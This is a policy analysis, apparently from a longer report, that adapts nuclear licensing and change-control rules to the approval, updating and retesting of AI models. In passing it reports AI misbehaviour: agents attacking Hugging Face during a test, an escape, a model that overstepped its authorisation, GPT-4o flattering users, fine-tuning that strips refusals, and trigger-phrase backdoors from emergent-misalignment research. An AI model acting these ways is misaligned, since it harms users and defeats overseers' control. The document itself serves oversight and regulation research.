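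The US government intervened in model releases in 2026 without fixed criteria or deadlines. Eastland and Cook reported in July that OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. OpenAI said the intervention was excessive for the safety problems officials had found, and Anthropic said the same of the export controls that made it withdraw two models in June.

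Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for a more regular arrangement, in which an independent regulator would vet the safety of AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan followed the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that supervises brokerage firms under the SEC's authority. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July, but Trump had not yet seen it.

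The plan resembled one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published the same week. Under his proposal, independent technical experts would review models. Government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests, and the industry would pay for staff and computing. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised it.

Industry funding could solve much of the staffing problem, since AI companies can afford salaries that a federal agency can't match. It also gives the largest companies influence over their regulator, and they might favour tests that are expensive for smaller competitors to pass. Eastland and Cook found no settled answer on how the administration's version would be funded, which assessments it would require or what the SEC would do. The plan offered companies the prospect of more certainty, but it had no review period to compare with the NRC's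 18 months.

### Whether developers can afford to wait

AI developers delayed their own work several times in 2026, although they often argue that the pace of AI leaves no time for a review. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

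OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the new model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Approving GPT-6 Astra would not have revealed that problem, which is a good reason to test each version.

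These delays show that the release date is partly a business choice. Both companies released new flagship models in September despite their pauses, so a wait of a few weeks seems tolerable. But the companies chose when to stop and resume, and none of the completed pauses came close to 18 months, so they are evidence only for a short review.

A company can reply that it will lose customers if it waits and its competitors don't, which is a serious objection to voluntary pauses. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Licensing handles domestic competition better than a pledge does because every company has to wait for the same review.

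Foreign developers are harder to regulate. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of models. The authority could require a licence to sell a foreign model in the United States, but it couldn't stop people from downloading one with open weights. Holding back an American model also prevents less harm if an equally capable foreign one is already available.

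This objection is stronger the longer the review takes. An 18-month wait could erase any plausible lead, while a one-month wait shortens it by about a month, and the developer can keep training the next model in the meantime. Because that work continues, a release review can achieve only so much. It doesn't slow development or make internal tests safer. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release decision.

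A licensing authority can still decide in time, but only if the process changes. For the example developer, the authority could review the plans during training, finish the quick tests within two weeks of receiving each version, and take another six weeks for a full review after a large step. During those six weeks, the developer could serve a limited group of customers if the model had passed the quick tests. If the authority missed its deadline, that limited access would continue but could not expand. Developers would object to this restriction, and the authority would still need enough reviewers to keep missed deadlines from becoming routine.

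## Controlling the developer's own changes after approval

If the authority fully reviews only large steps, it has to say which smaller changes a developer may make without approval. Reactor operators also make smaller changes, such as replacing a valve or rewriting a procedure. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator judges whether a change needs the NRC's approval, and the NRC can check that judgement afterwards.

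This arrangement is attractive for AI because it doesn't delay routine work. But it depends on the operator knowing what a change will affect, and a developer that retrains a model often can't know that.

### How an operator decides whether to ask

The operator starts by screening the change against the plant's safety analysis report. A change counts only if it affects a design function, how staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) gives the example of new bearings for a pump. The report may not mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump has to do, so the operator must consider whether the new bearings could affect the pump's performance.

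A change that requires new technical specifications always needs a licence amendment. For other changes that pass the screening, the operator applies eight criteria from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It needs an amendment before it goes ahead if the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already analyses;
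2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any already analysed;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed;
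7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment building;
8. depart from the method of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The last criterion prevents an operator from switching to a more lenient calculation, putting the new result in its report, and then claiming that a later physical change stays within the approved analysis.

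If the change meets none of the criteria, the operator can proceed. It has to write down its reasons and send the NRC a brief description of its changes at least every 24 months. It has to keep records of physical changes until the licence ends, and records of tests and new procedures for five years. If the change meets even one criterion, the operator has to apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC to review the change, which may still be safe.

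### What Millstone showed

In August 1995, George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, petitioned the NRC about the company's Millstone plant in Connecticut. The safety analysis for unit 1 assumed that workers would normally move about a third of the fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, after letting it cool for 250 hours. For years they had moved all of it, sometimes as soon as 65 hours after shutdown. This shortened the outage, but it put more heat into the pool than the analysis had assumed.

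The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the practice without recognising that it broke the licence. By spring 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut down. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but unit 1 never did. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million.

Millstone showed that a plant can come to differ from its safety analysis report even under the oversight of both the operator and the regulator. The NRC calls such differences "de facto changes" because nobody proposed them and so nobody evaluated them beforehand. A rule that depends on the operator comparing each change with a document fails if the document no longer describes the plant.

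The scrutiny that followed also exposed problems in the rule, which dated from 1962. It required approval for any change involving an "unreviewed safety question", which existed if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, those words covered an increase of any size, and the NRC said this reading placed a significant burden on the industry with no clear safety benefit. The term "unreviewed safety question" also led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the NRC needed to review it. A further test, whether the change reduced a "margin of safety", had no agreed meaning.

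The 1999 revision dropped the term and allowed minimal increases. Operators can rely on engineering judgement for frequencies. They don't have to count an increase if the uncertainties are too large for them to reasonably conclude that anything has changed.

Without NRC approval, a change may raise the calculated radiation dose from an accident by up to 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. The new dose must also meet any stricter guideline for that accident. In one of the NRC's examples, a change would raise the dose to control-room staff from 4 rem to 4.5, against a limit of 5. The margin is 1 rem, so the operator may add only 0.1 rem without approval and must apply for approval to make this change.

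The allowance shrinks as a plant approaches the limit, but an operator can use it repeatedly. The example reactor's calculated dose was 3 rem against a criterion of 25, so one change could add 2.2 rem, a tenth of the remaining margin. If no stricter guideline applied, ten successive changes that each used the full allowance would raise the dose to about 17 rem (25 − 22 × 0.9^10) without advance NRC approval. This increase is tolerable because the dose can't pass 25 rem. An AI developer's small changes could add up in the same way, but there is no fixed limit on harm to cap the total.

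### The 2026 proposal

The NRC's July 2026 package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators meet the first two criteria with numbers from a probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC must already have accepted the assessment for another use, and the plant must keep adequate safety margins and layers of protection. The other six criteria would still apply.

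The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent safety advisers, gives the numerical limits. Each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million a year to the frequency of core damage and less than 5 in 100 million a year to the frequency of a large early release. The plant's total would also have to stay below the NRC's usual benchmarks, including 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage. A plant that starts at half that figure would have room for about 100 changes of the maximum size. The committee supports the package at a high level but notes that using risk assessments this way raises questions about their quality, their uncertainty and the effect of later updates.

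The NRC would also relax the eighth criterion. An operator now usually needs approval to replace an old computer model of its plant with a better one, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve an operator's programme for validating its models and measuring their uncertainty. The operator could then change a method without further approval if the programme covered that method and the new version passed its validation. The NRC says a generic programme would not be appropriate because reactors and calculations differ too much.

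Companies building a certified design would also get more freedom. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (*Nuclear News*, 2026) reports that the package would drop "increased standardization" as a criterion for changes to design certifications.

These changes are still only a proposal, so operators have to use the 1999 criteria. At a July meeting recorded in the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), an agency official spoke of finalising the changes later in the year.

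An AI authority couldn't copy the numerical approach, because no developer has a risk assessment good enough to detect a change of 5 in 10 million. The proposal on methods would be more useful, since tests for AI models go out of date quickly and developers need to replace them, but the new tests would be hard to validate. A reactor operator can check its computer model against measured temperatures and pressures, while a developer has no comparable measurement to show that a new test of dangerous behaviour predicts what a model will do in use.

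### Three updates to the example model

Suppose the authority approved the example model as a chat assistant. It can search the web when a user asks, but a person has to approve anything else it does outside the chat. In testing it refused 98% of 2,000 dangerous requests and solved 30% of 200 hacking tasks, below the limit of 50%. The safety case analyses two kinds of accident, one in which a user gets harmful help and one in which a user acts on bad advice.

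The developer now wants to make three updates. It will change the system instructions, the standing text it places before every conversation, so that the model stops adding warnings to medical answers. It will fine-tune the model briefly to give it a warmer tone. It will also let the model use internet tools to browse, run programs and send messages for hours without anyone approving each step.

| Criterion, restated for AI | New instructions | Fine-tune for tone | Unattended tools |
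|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known accident more frequent | Testable | Testable if a suitable test exists | Probably yes |
| 2. Safeguard more likely to fail | Testable | Testable if a suitable test exists | Probably yes |
| 3. Known accident more harmful | No baseline | No baseline | No baseline |
| 4. Failed safeguard more harmful | No baseline | No baseline | No baseline |
| 5. New type of accident | Probably no | Hard to foresee | Yes |
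| 6. Safeguard fails with a new result | Probably no | Hard to foresee | Yes |
| 7. Limit on a safeguard altered | No | No, if tests stay within limits | Yes |
| 8. Different test method | No | No | Yes |

The first two criteria translate fairly well, because the developer can run the same tests on the old and new versions. NRC staff said in 1997 that to judge a change to a reactor, an operator has to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same method. Likewise, a developer that tests the new model with better tools or easier questions can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the update.

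The NRC's treatment of uncertainty doesn't suit AI, though. Suppose the new instructions cut the refusal rate from 98% to 97.5%, so that the model complies with 50 of the 2,000 dangerous test requests instead of 40. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so under the NRC's guidance the developer could ignore it. But if 10,000 of the model's 100 million daily requests are dangerous, a real change of that size would mean 50 more harmful answers every day. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 14,000 test requests for each version. An AI rule should therefore require the developer to run a large enough test to show that any increase in harmful answers is smaller than a stated amount.

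The third and fourth criteria have no baseline, because nobody can calculate the harm from a model the way engineers calculate a dose. If the authority applied the 10% formula to the hacking score, the allowance would be too small to measure. The model is 20 points below its limit, so an update could add 2 points without approval, but with only 200 tasks, chance can move the score by about 7 points either way.

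The developer can apply criterion 5 without any of these numbers. Neither accident in the safety case involves the model acting on its own against a third party, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Unattended internet access makes that kind of accident possible, so the developer needs approval. The weights have not changed, so a rule that covered only training would have missed this change, the most important of the three. Criterion 5 is the most useful one for AI because it requires only a list of the accidents the developer has analysed, not estimates of how often they happen or how much harm they do.

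This control works only if the developer's safety case lists specific types of accident. The NRC doesn't treat a new cause of an analysed accident as a different type of accident. If a safety case listed "harm to third parties" as one type, nearly everything the model could do would already be on the list. The authority should make developers describe each accident by who or what starts it, how the harm happens and who suffers it.

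Criteria 6 to 8 also cover the unattended tools, if the licence names the safeguards and the tests. The update removes human approval, which the safety case relied on. A monitor built to read chat messages may not detect an attack made up of harmless-looking commands, and tests of single replies can't measure what the model does over several hours.

The fine-tune for tone is the hardest case because the developer isn't trying to give the model any new ability or permission, and so has no obvious reason to expect a new accident.

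### Small changes with distant effects

An engineer who replaces a pump's bearings can trace what the pump is connected to, but a neural network has no separate part that controls tone. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so fine-tuning a model to make its replies friendlier can also change how often it refuses a request or tells the truth.

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

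OpenAI said the GPT-4o update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that, together, the changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. In writing its 1999 rule, the NRC worried about the opposite case, in which an operator evaluates several changes together and a good one hides a bad one. The GPT-4o case suggests that a developer has to test changes both separately and in combination.

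The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. If the company had applied the eight criteria, it could honestly have concluded that the update met none of them.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) produced similar side effects experimentally by fine-tuning five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed,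 so a developer that ran only those benchmarks would have approved the update.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it obeyed rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and for a smaller Llama 2 model from Meta it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Developers have improved their safety training since then, so these figures aren't estimates for a 2026 model, but they show that training can have side effects that have little to do with its purpose.

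In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, where the original GPT-4o never did, and about 6% of the time on a broader set chosen in advance. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it.

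This training data was deliberately bad, and a developer adjusting its model's tone wouldn't use anything like it. The study is more relevant to how an authority should test updates. In one version, the team included insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. A regression test, which checks whether an update has made anything worse, would have missed the problem unless it included the phrase.

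Screening therefore doesn't work for changes to a model's weights. A reactor operator can decide without further analysis that a change to the plant's car park doesn't affect safety, but a developer can't assume the same of a fine-tune, even one meant to change only the model's tone. It has to run the full set of tests each time. It can still screen changes to the software around the model, such as a new billing page, much as a reactor operator does.

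### What existing rules ask of a changed model

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on changes. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a report on each covered model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They have to update the report if they have reason to believe their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could require an update include further training, new tools and more computation during use. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish its new risk assessment before it releases the changed model.

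For its most capable models, a company also has to send an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed. The example developer would make three updates in those six months. The code clearly covers unattended internet tools. It would cover the fine-tune for tone only if the developer thought the change was material, and OpenAI would probably not have thought so in April 2025. The AI Office also receives the report without having to approve the change.

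California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves that phrase undefined and requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it can avoid many reports by writing a narrow definition. Nuclear operators also make the first decision about their own changes, but they use eight criteria written by the NRC.

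The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a better precedent for frequent updates. The NRC already cites the FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models as a reason to approve a validation programme instead of each model. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve future changes in advance, under a power that Congress gave it in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

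For example, a company that sells software for finding bleeding in brain scans might want to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan could require the software to find at least 95% of bleeds in a separate set of scans, with no fall in accuracy for older patients. If the retrained version failed either requirement, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

A developer could write such a plan for the fine-tune for tone, stating how much training it intends to do, which tests the new version must pass and how it will restore the old one. It couldn't write one for unattended internet access, because the FDA's approach requires specific changes that keep a device within its intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the authority would have to approve plans for narrow kinds of update. A plan can also miss problems that its tests don't cover. GPT-4o's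 April update might well have passed the tests in a plan written in March, because nobody had thought to measure flattery.

### What an AI version would need

Change control can still work in a modified form if the developer makes the first judgement about each change, but under criteria that the authority writes and with less freedom to dismiss uncertain effects. The rule would need at least a baseline document, a set of regression tests, a list of changes that always require approval, and records that an auditor can check. Changes that customers or other outsiders make need separate rules.

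The baseline document would do the job of the safety analysis report. It would describe the approved model, its system instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and list the accidents the developer has analysed and the limits on each safeguard. The developer would update it with every release. It could also record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer's servers could check the hash automatically, which would make one kind of Millstone problem easy to catch. Somebody would still have to check that the company's daily practice matched the rest of the document.

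The regression tests should cover behaviour far from the purpose of the update, including honesty, refusals, flattery and long tasks with tools. The developer would run them, using the same methods, on the new version, the previous one and the last one that the authority fully reviewed. The authority should keep some of the tests secret and add new ones after each incident. Since no tests will cover everything, the developer should also give a model with changed weights to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. Expert testers who think something is wrong should be able to delay a release even if the scores look good, which OpenAI's testers couldn't do in 2025.

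The list of changes that always need approval would work like a reactor's technical specifications. It should include new tools or permissions, the removal of human approval, weaker filters or monitoring, a new method of testing for dangerous abilities, and further training beyond a set amount of computation. It should also include publishing the weights, which the developer could never reverse. The list has to be short enough for the authority to handle. If it covered every edit to the system instructions, OpenAI would have needed permission for the emergency fix it made on 27 April. A developer should be able to tighten a safeguard or restore an approved version immediately and report it afterwards.

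The records should contain the reasons for each decision, including decisions that a change was too small to matter. The NRC's 24-month reporting interval is too long, because the example developer would have replaced its model 12 times by then. The developer could instead file a short report within a few days of each release and keep the full test results for as long as anyone uses that version. An auditor could then pick releases at random, repeat the tests and ask why the developer hadn't applied for approval. If a change had needed approval, the developer would have to go back to the last approved version while the authority reviewed the change.

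## Keeping a model within its approved limits when others can improve it

Change control covers only what the licensee does. That is enough for a reactor, because nobody else can make the plant more powerful. The licence and the technical specifications set the maximum heat output. To exceed it, the operator must show that the plant would still be safe at the higher output and get the NRC to approve the increase, called a power uprate. A large uprate may also require new turbines.

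The smallest uprates, below 2%, come from measuring the reactor's power more precisely, according to the NRC's *Types of Power Uprates*. A safety analysis has to allow for the reactor running slightly above the power its instruments show. With a 2% allowance, the analysis of the example reactor would assume 3,060 megawatts of heat, although the licence permits 3,000. If a better flowmeter cuts the possible error to 0.4%, the operator can ask to run at about 3,048 megawatts, because the true power would still not exceed 3,060. The NRC changed its rules so that the allowance can match the measured uncertainty, according to Power Magazine.

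In January 2004 the NRC approved an uprate of this kind at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Westinghouse then told the owner that the flowmeter might be too inaccurate to support the increase. Before using the new limit, the owner asked the NRC to restore the old one, and the NRC agreed a week later, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The allowance at Fort Calhoun had to cover only measurement errors, but a safety margin for an AI model also has to cover any ability that other people add after the test.

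### Gains without the developer

After a model is approved, others can make it more capable without its developer's help. They can fine-tune it on new data, write a better scaffold for it, or find a better way of using it, such as a cleverer prompt, more computing time or more attempts. This last approach is called elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a safety test found and the ability a more determined user can bring out.

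Scaffolds and elicitation overlap because many scaffolds work by giving the model more attempts. Neither changes the weights, so checking the hash of the weights file would not detect either one.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for such gains, which is how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. The estimates are rough and concern models that are now obsolete, but measuring gains this way shows a weakness in any compute threshold. A model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations is below a threshold of 10^26, but a fivefold gain would make it perform like one trained with 1.25 × 10^26.

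One person can produce a large gain. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built as an independent researcher from existing models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The system produced up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, working separately with text, images and code. Three AI judges then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and chose the best two, because often only a few candidates had reached the right answer.

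The system scored 72.9% on puzzles that the test's organisers keep private, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model scored 54.2%. Land's paper has not been peer-reviewed, but the organisers ran that test themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Google had changed its model, and a licence for either model would not have covered the combination.

### One model, two harnesses and a limit of 80%

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness makes the model write down anything it will need for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

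If this test measured a dangerous ability and a licence required a score below 80%, Astra would pass on the Standard harness at all six reasoning-effort settings, with scores from 17.5% to 62.7%. It would fail at all six on the other harness, scoring from 96.7% to 99.9%. The licence would therefore have to specify which harness to use.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then in official use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it uses both settings in its own products, so its customers already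 had the more capable version.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets people compare different companies' models under the same conditions. A licensing authority needs to know what users could do with the model, so it should use the higher score.

### How large the gaps are

An earlier section mentioned a gap of about 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software-repair test. Newer models can show gaps at least as large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

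The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much computing time affects AI models' test results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The team gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance, and let them submit up to 999 answers. The models were told whether each answer was right in only one of the test's two versions. The team also used earlier results from two hacking tests, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

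Larger allowances substantially improved scores in hacking, advanced mathematics and some other fields. Newer models usually scored higher with a large allowance, so a test with a small fixed allowance may understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, and a determined attacker might get more out of the models. Telling the model when it has succeeded is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

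The gap can differ greatly between models even on the same test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared scores on a set of hacking challenges with and without a spending cap of $0.80 per challenge. Removing the cap added 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which already solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80 each.

Some evidence from programming suggests that scaffolds now matter less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range may have narrowed partly because fewer scaffolds were compared and because higher scores leave less room to improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, each with three scaffolds, on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the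 variation in results and the model 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. But one model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the other two.

These findings are compatible with the large gaps elsewhere, because all three programming scaffolds gave the models adequate tools, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 harness took away reasoning the model needed. An authority can't assume that a small gap in programming means a small gap in hacking or biology.

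Adding questions to a test does little to solve the problem. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 tests of AI agents and rated how reliably each test ranked the agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised those scores by less than 0.1. Testers with money to spare should therefore try more scaffolds before writing more questions.

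### Setting a safety margin

As at the hold points during training, the authority needs a margin below its limit, and here the margin has to cover these gaps too. The highest acceptable score is:

limit − measurement error − present gap − (monthly growth of the gap × months until the next test)

The example model scored 30% on its 200 hacking tasks, against a limit of 50%, and chance can move that score by about 7 points. Suppose that outside experts got 8 points more than the developer did from its earlier models, and that new scaffolds added another point each month. If the authority retests the model every four months, the highest acceptable score is:

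50 − 7 − 8 − (1 × 4) = 31%

The model passes narrowly. If the authority retests it once a year, the highest acceptable score falls to 23% and the model fails. The developer can therefore sell a more capable model if the authority retests it more often.

The margin can also block models that turn out to have a small gap. The 8-point allowance comes from earlier models and could be wrong for the example model. If better testing raised its score by only 2.6 points, as removing the cap did for GPT-5.5, it would score about 33%. If it gained 18.8 points, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, it would score about 49%. A margin large enough to cover the larger gain would keep many models with small gaps off the market.

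A fixed allowance also rewards weak testing, because a developer that uses a poor scaffold gets a lower score and still subtracts only 8 points. Measuring the gap on the new model before approval would be better. The authority would then compare the higher score with a limit of 39%, which drops the 8-point allowance but keeps those for chance and future growth. The model would pass at 33% and fail at 49%.

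Computing is unlikely to be the main expense. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 50 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000, compared with the $4.8 million a day the example developer would lose by leaving its chips idle. Skilled testers are probably harder to find than computing power.

The growth rate is the least certain number in the formula. The authority could estimate it by retesting old models with new scaffolds and recording how their scores change. However, one breakthrough could still raise scores more in a week than they rose in the previous year.

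### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

For an open-weight model, the formula has no next test at which the authority could withdraw its approval, because people already have copies. On the assumptions above, outside experts would get 38% from the example model at release and could reach the 50% limit after a year, even without fine-tuning it.

OpenAI tried to anticipate fine-tuning before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on difficult tasks related to biological threats, with access to the web, and on hacking challenges, with access to programming tools. They also removed its tendency to refuse.

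The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

This is a much better test for an open-weight licence than testing the model as released. OpenAI's team had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, which makes the result more reassuring. But the result applies only to the training methods and data available in August 2025. Later attackers can use better methods or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

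A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text useful for making biological weapons. The models stayed poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of related text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a scaffold that searches the web could undo much of the benefit. Filtering is also less suited to preventing hacking, which depends on ordinary programming knowledge that the developer wants the model to have.

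Other researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to retrain. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks and reported that their safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes only a different random starting number, could defeat the protection.

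At best, tamper-resistance methods make an attack harder. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can still train the model to gain the capabilities it lacks. A licensing authority should therefore treat tamper resistance as a delay, and should approve open weights only if the risk would be acceptable after the protection fails.

### Testing as hard as an attacker would

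Developers and authorities broadly agree that safety testers should try as hard as an attacker would, but nobody has settled how hard that is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers can always find another way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer half marks on this question because its policy listed fine-tuning and tool use among its methods but gave no evidence that they would match what an attacker might do.

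Outsiders can find abilities that a developer missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests found. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) propose paying the public to look for such abilities. They hosted tracks open to outside AI teams at two hacking competitions, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% and top 10%, respectively, and the prizes totaled $7,500.

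An authority could run a competition like this at every retest. Before the model is released, the authority would have to limit entry to vetted people, because entrants need access to the model. It should also keep the most effective dangerous scaffolds secret, because revealing them would help the people the competition is meant to guard against.

### Approvals that expire

A reactor operator keeps its licence for decades because the plant's maximum output doesn't rise on its own. Better scaffolds can make an AI model more capable after it is approved, so the approval should lapse after a few months unless the model passes a new test with the best scaffolds then available. Some events should trigger an earlier retest, such as the release of a scaffold that adds 10 points on a public test, or the discovery that the original test harness was faulty. A faulty harness would be the equivalent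 of the doubtful flowmeter at Fort Calhoun.

Retesting becomes a burden if developers keep old versions in service. The example developer releases six versions a year. If it offers each one for two years, it will have 12 in use at a time, and testing them every four months means 36 retests a year. Five such developers would need 180. If each retest takes one person two weeks, the work would occupy about eight full-time testers. The authority could reduce the load by making developers retire old versions sooner, but customers who had built products on them would have to switch versions.

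### Duties on the people who modify a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the company responsible for a model is its "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

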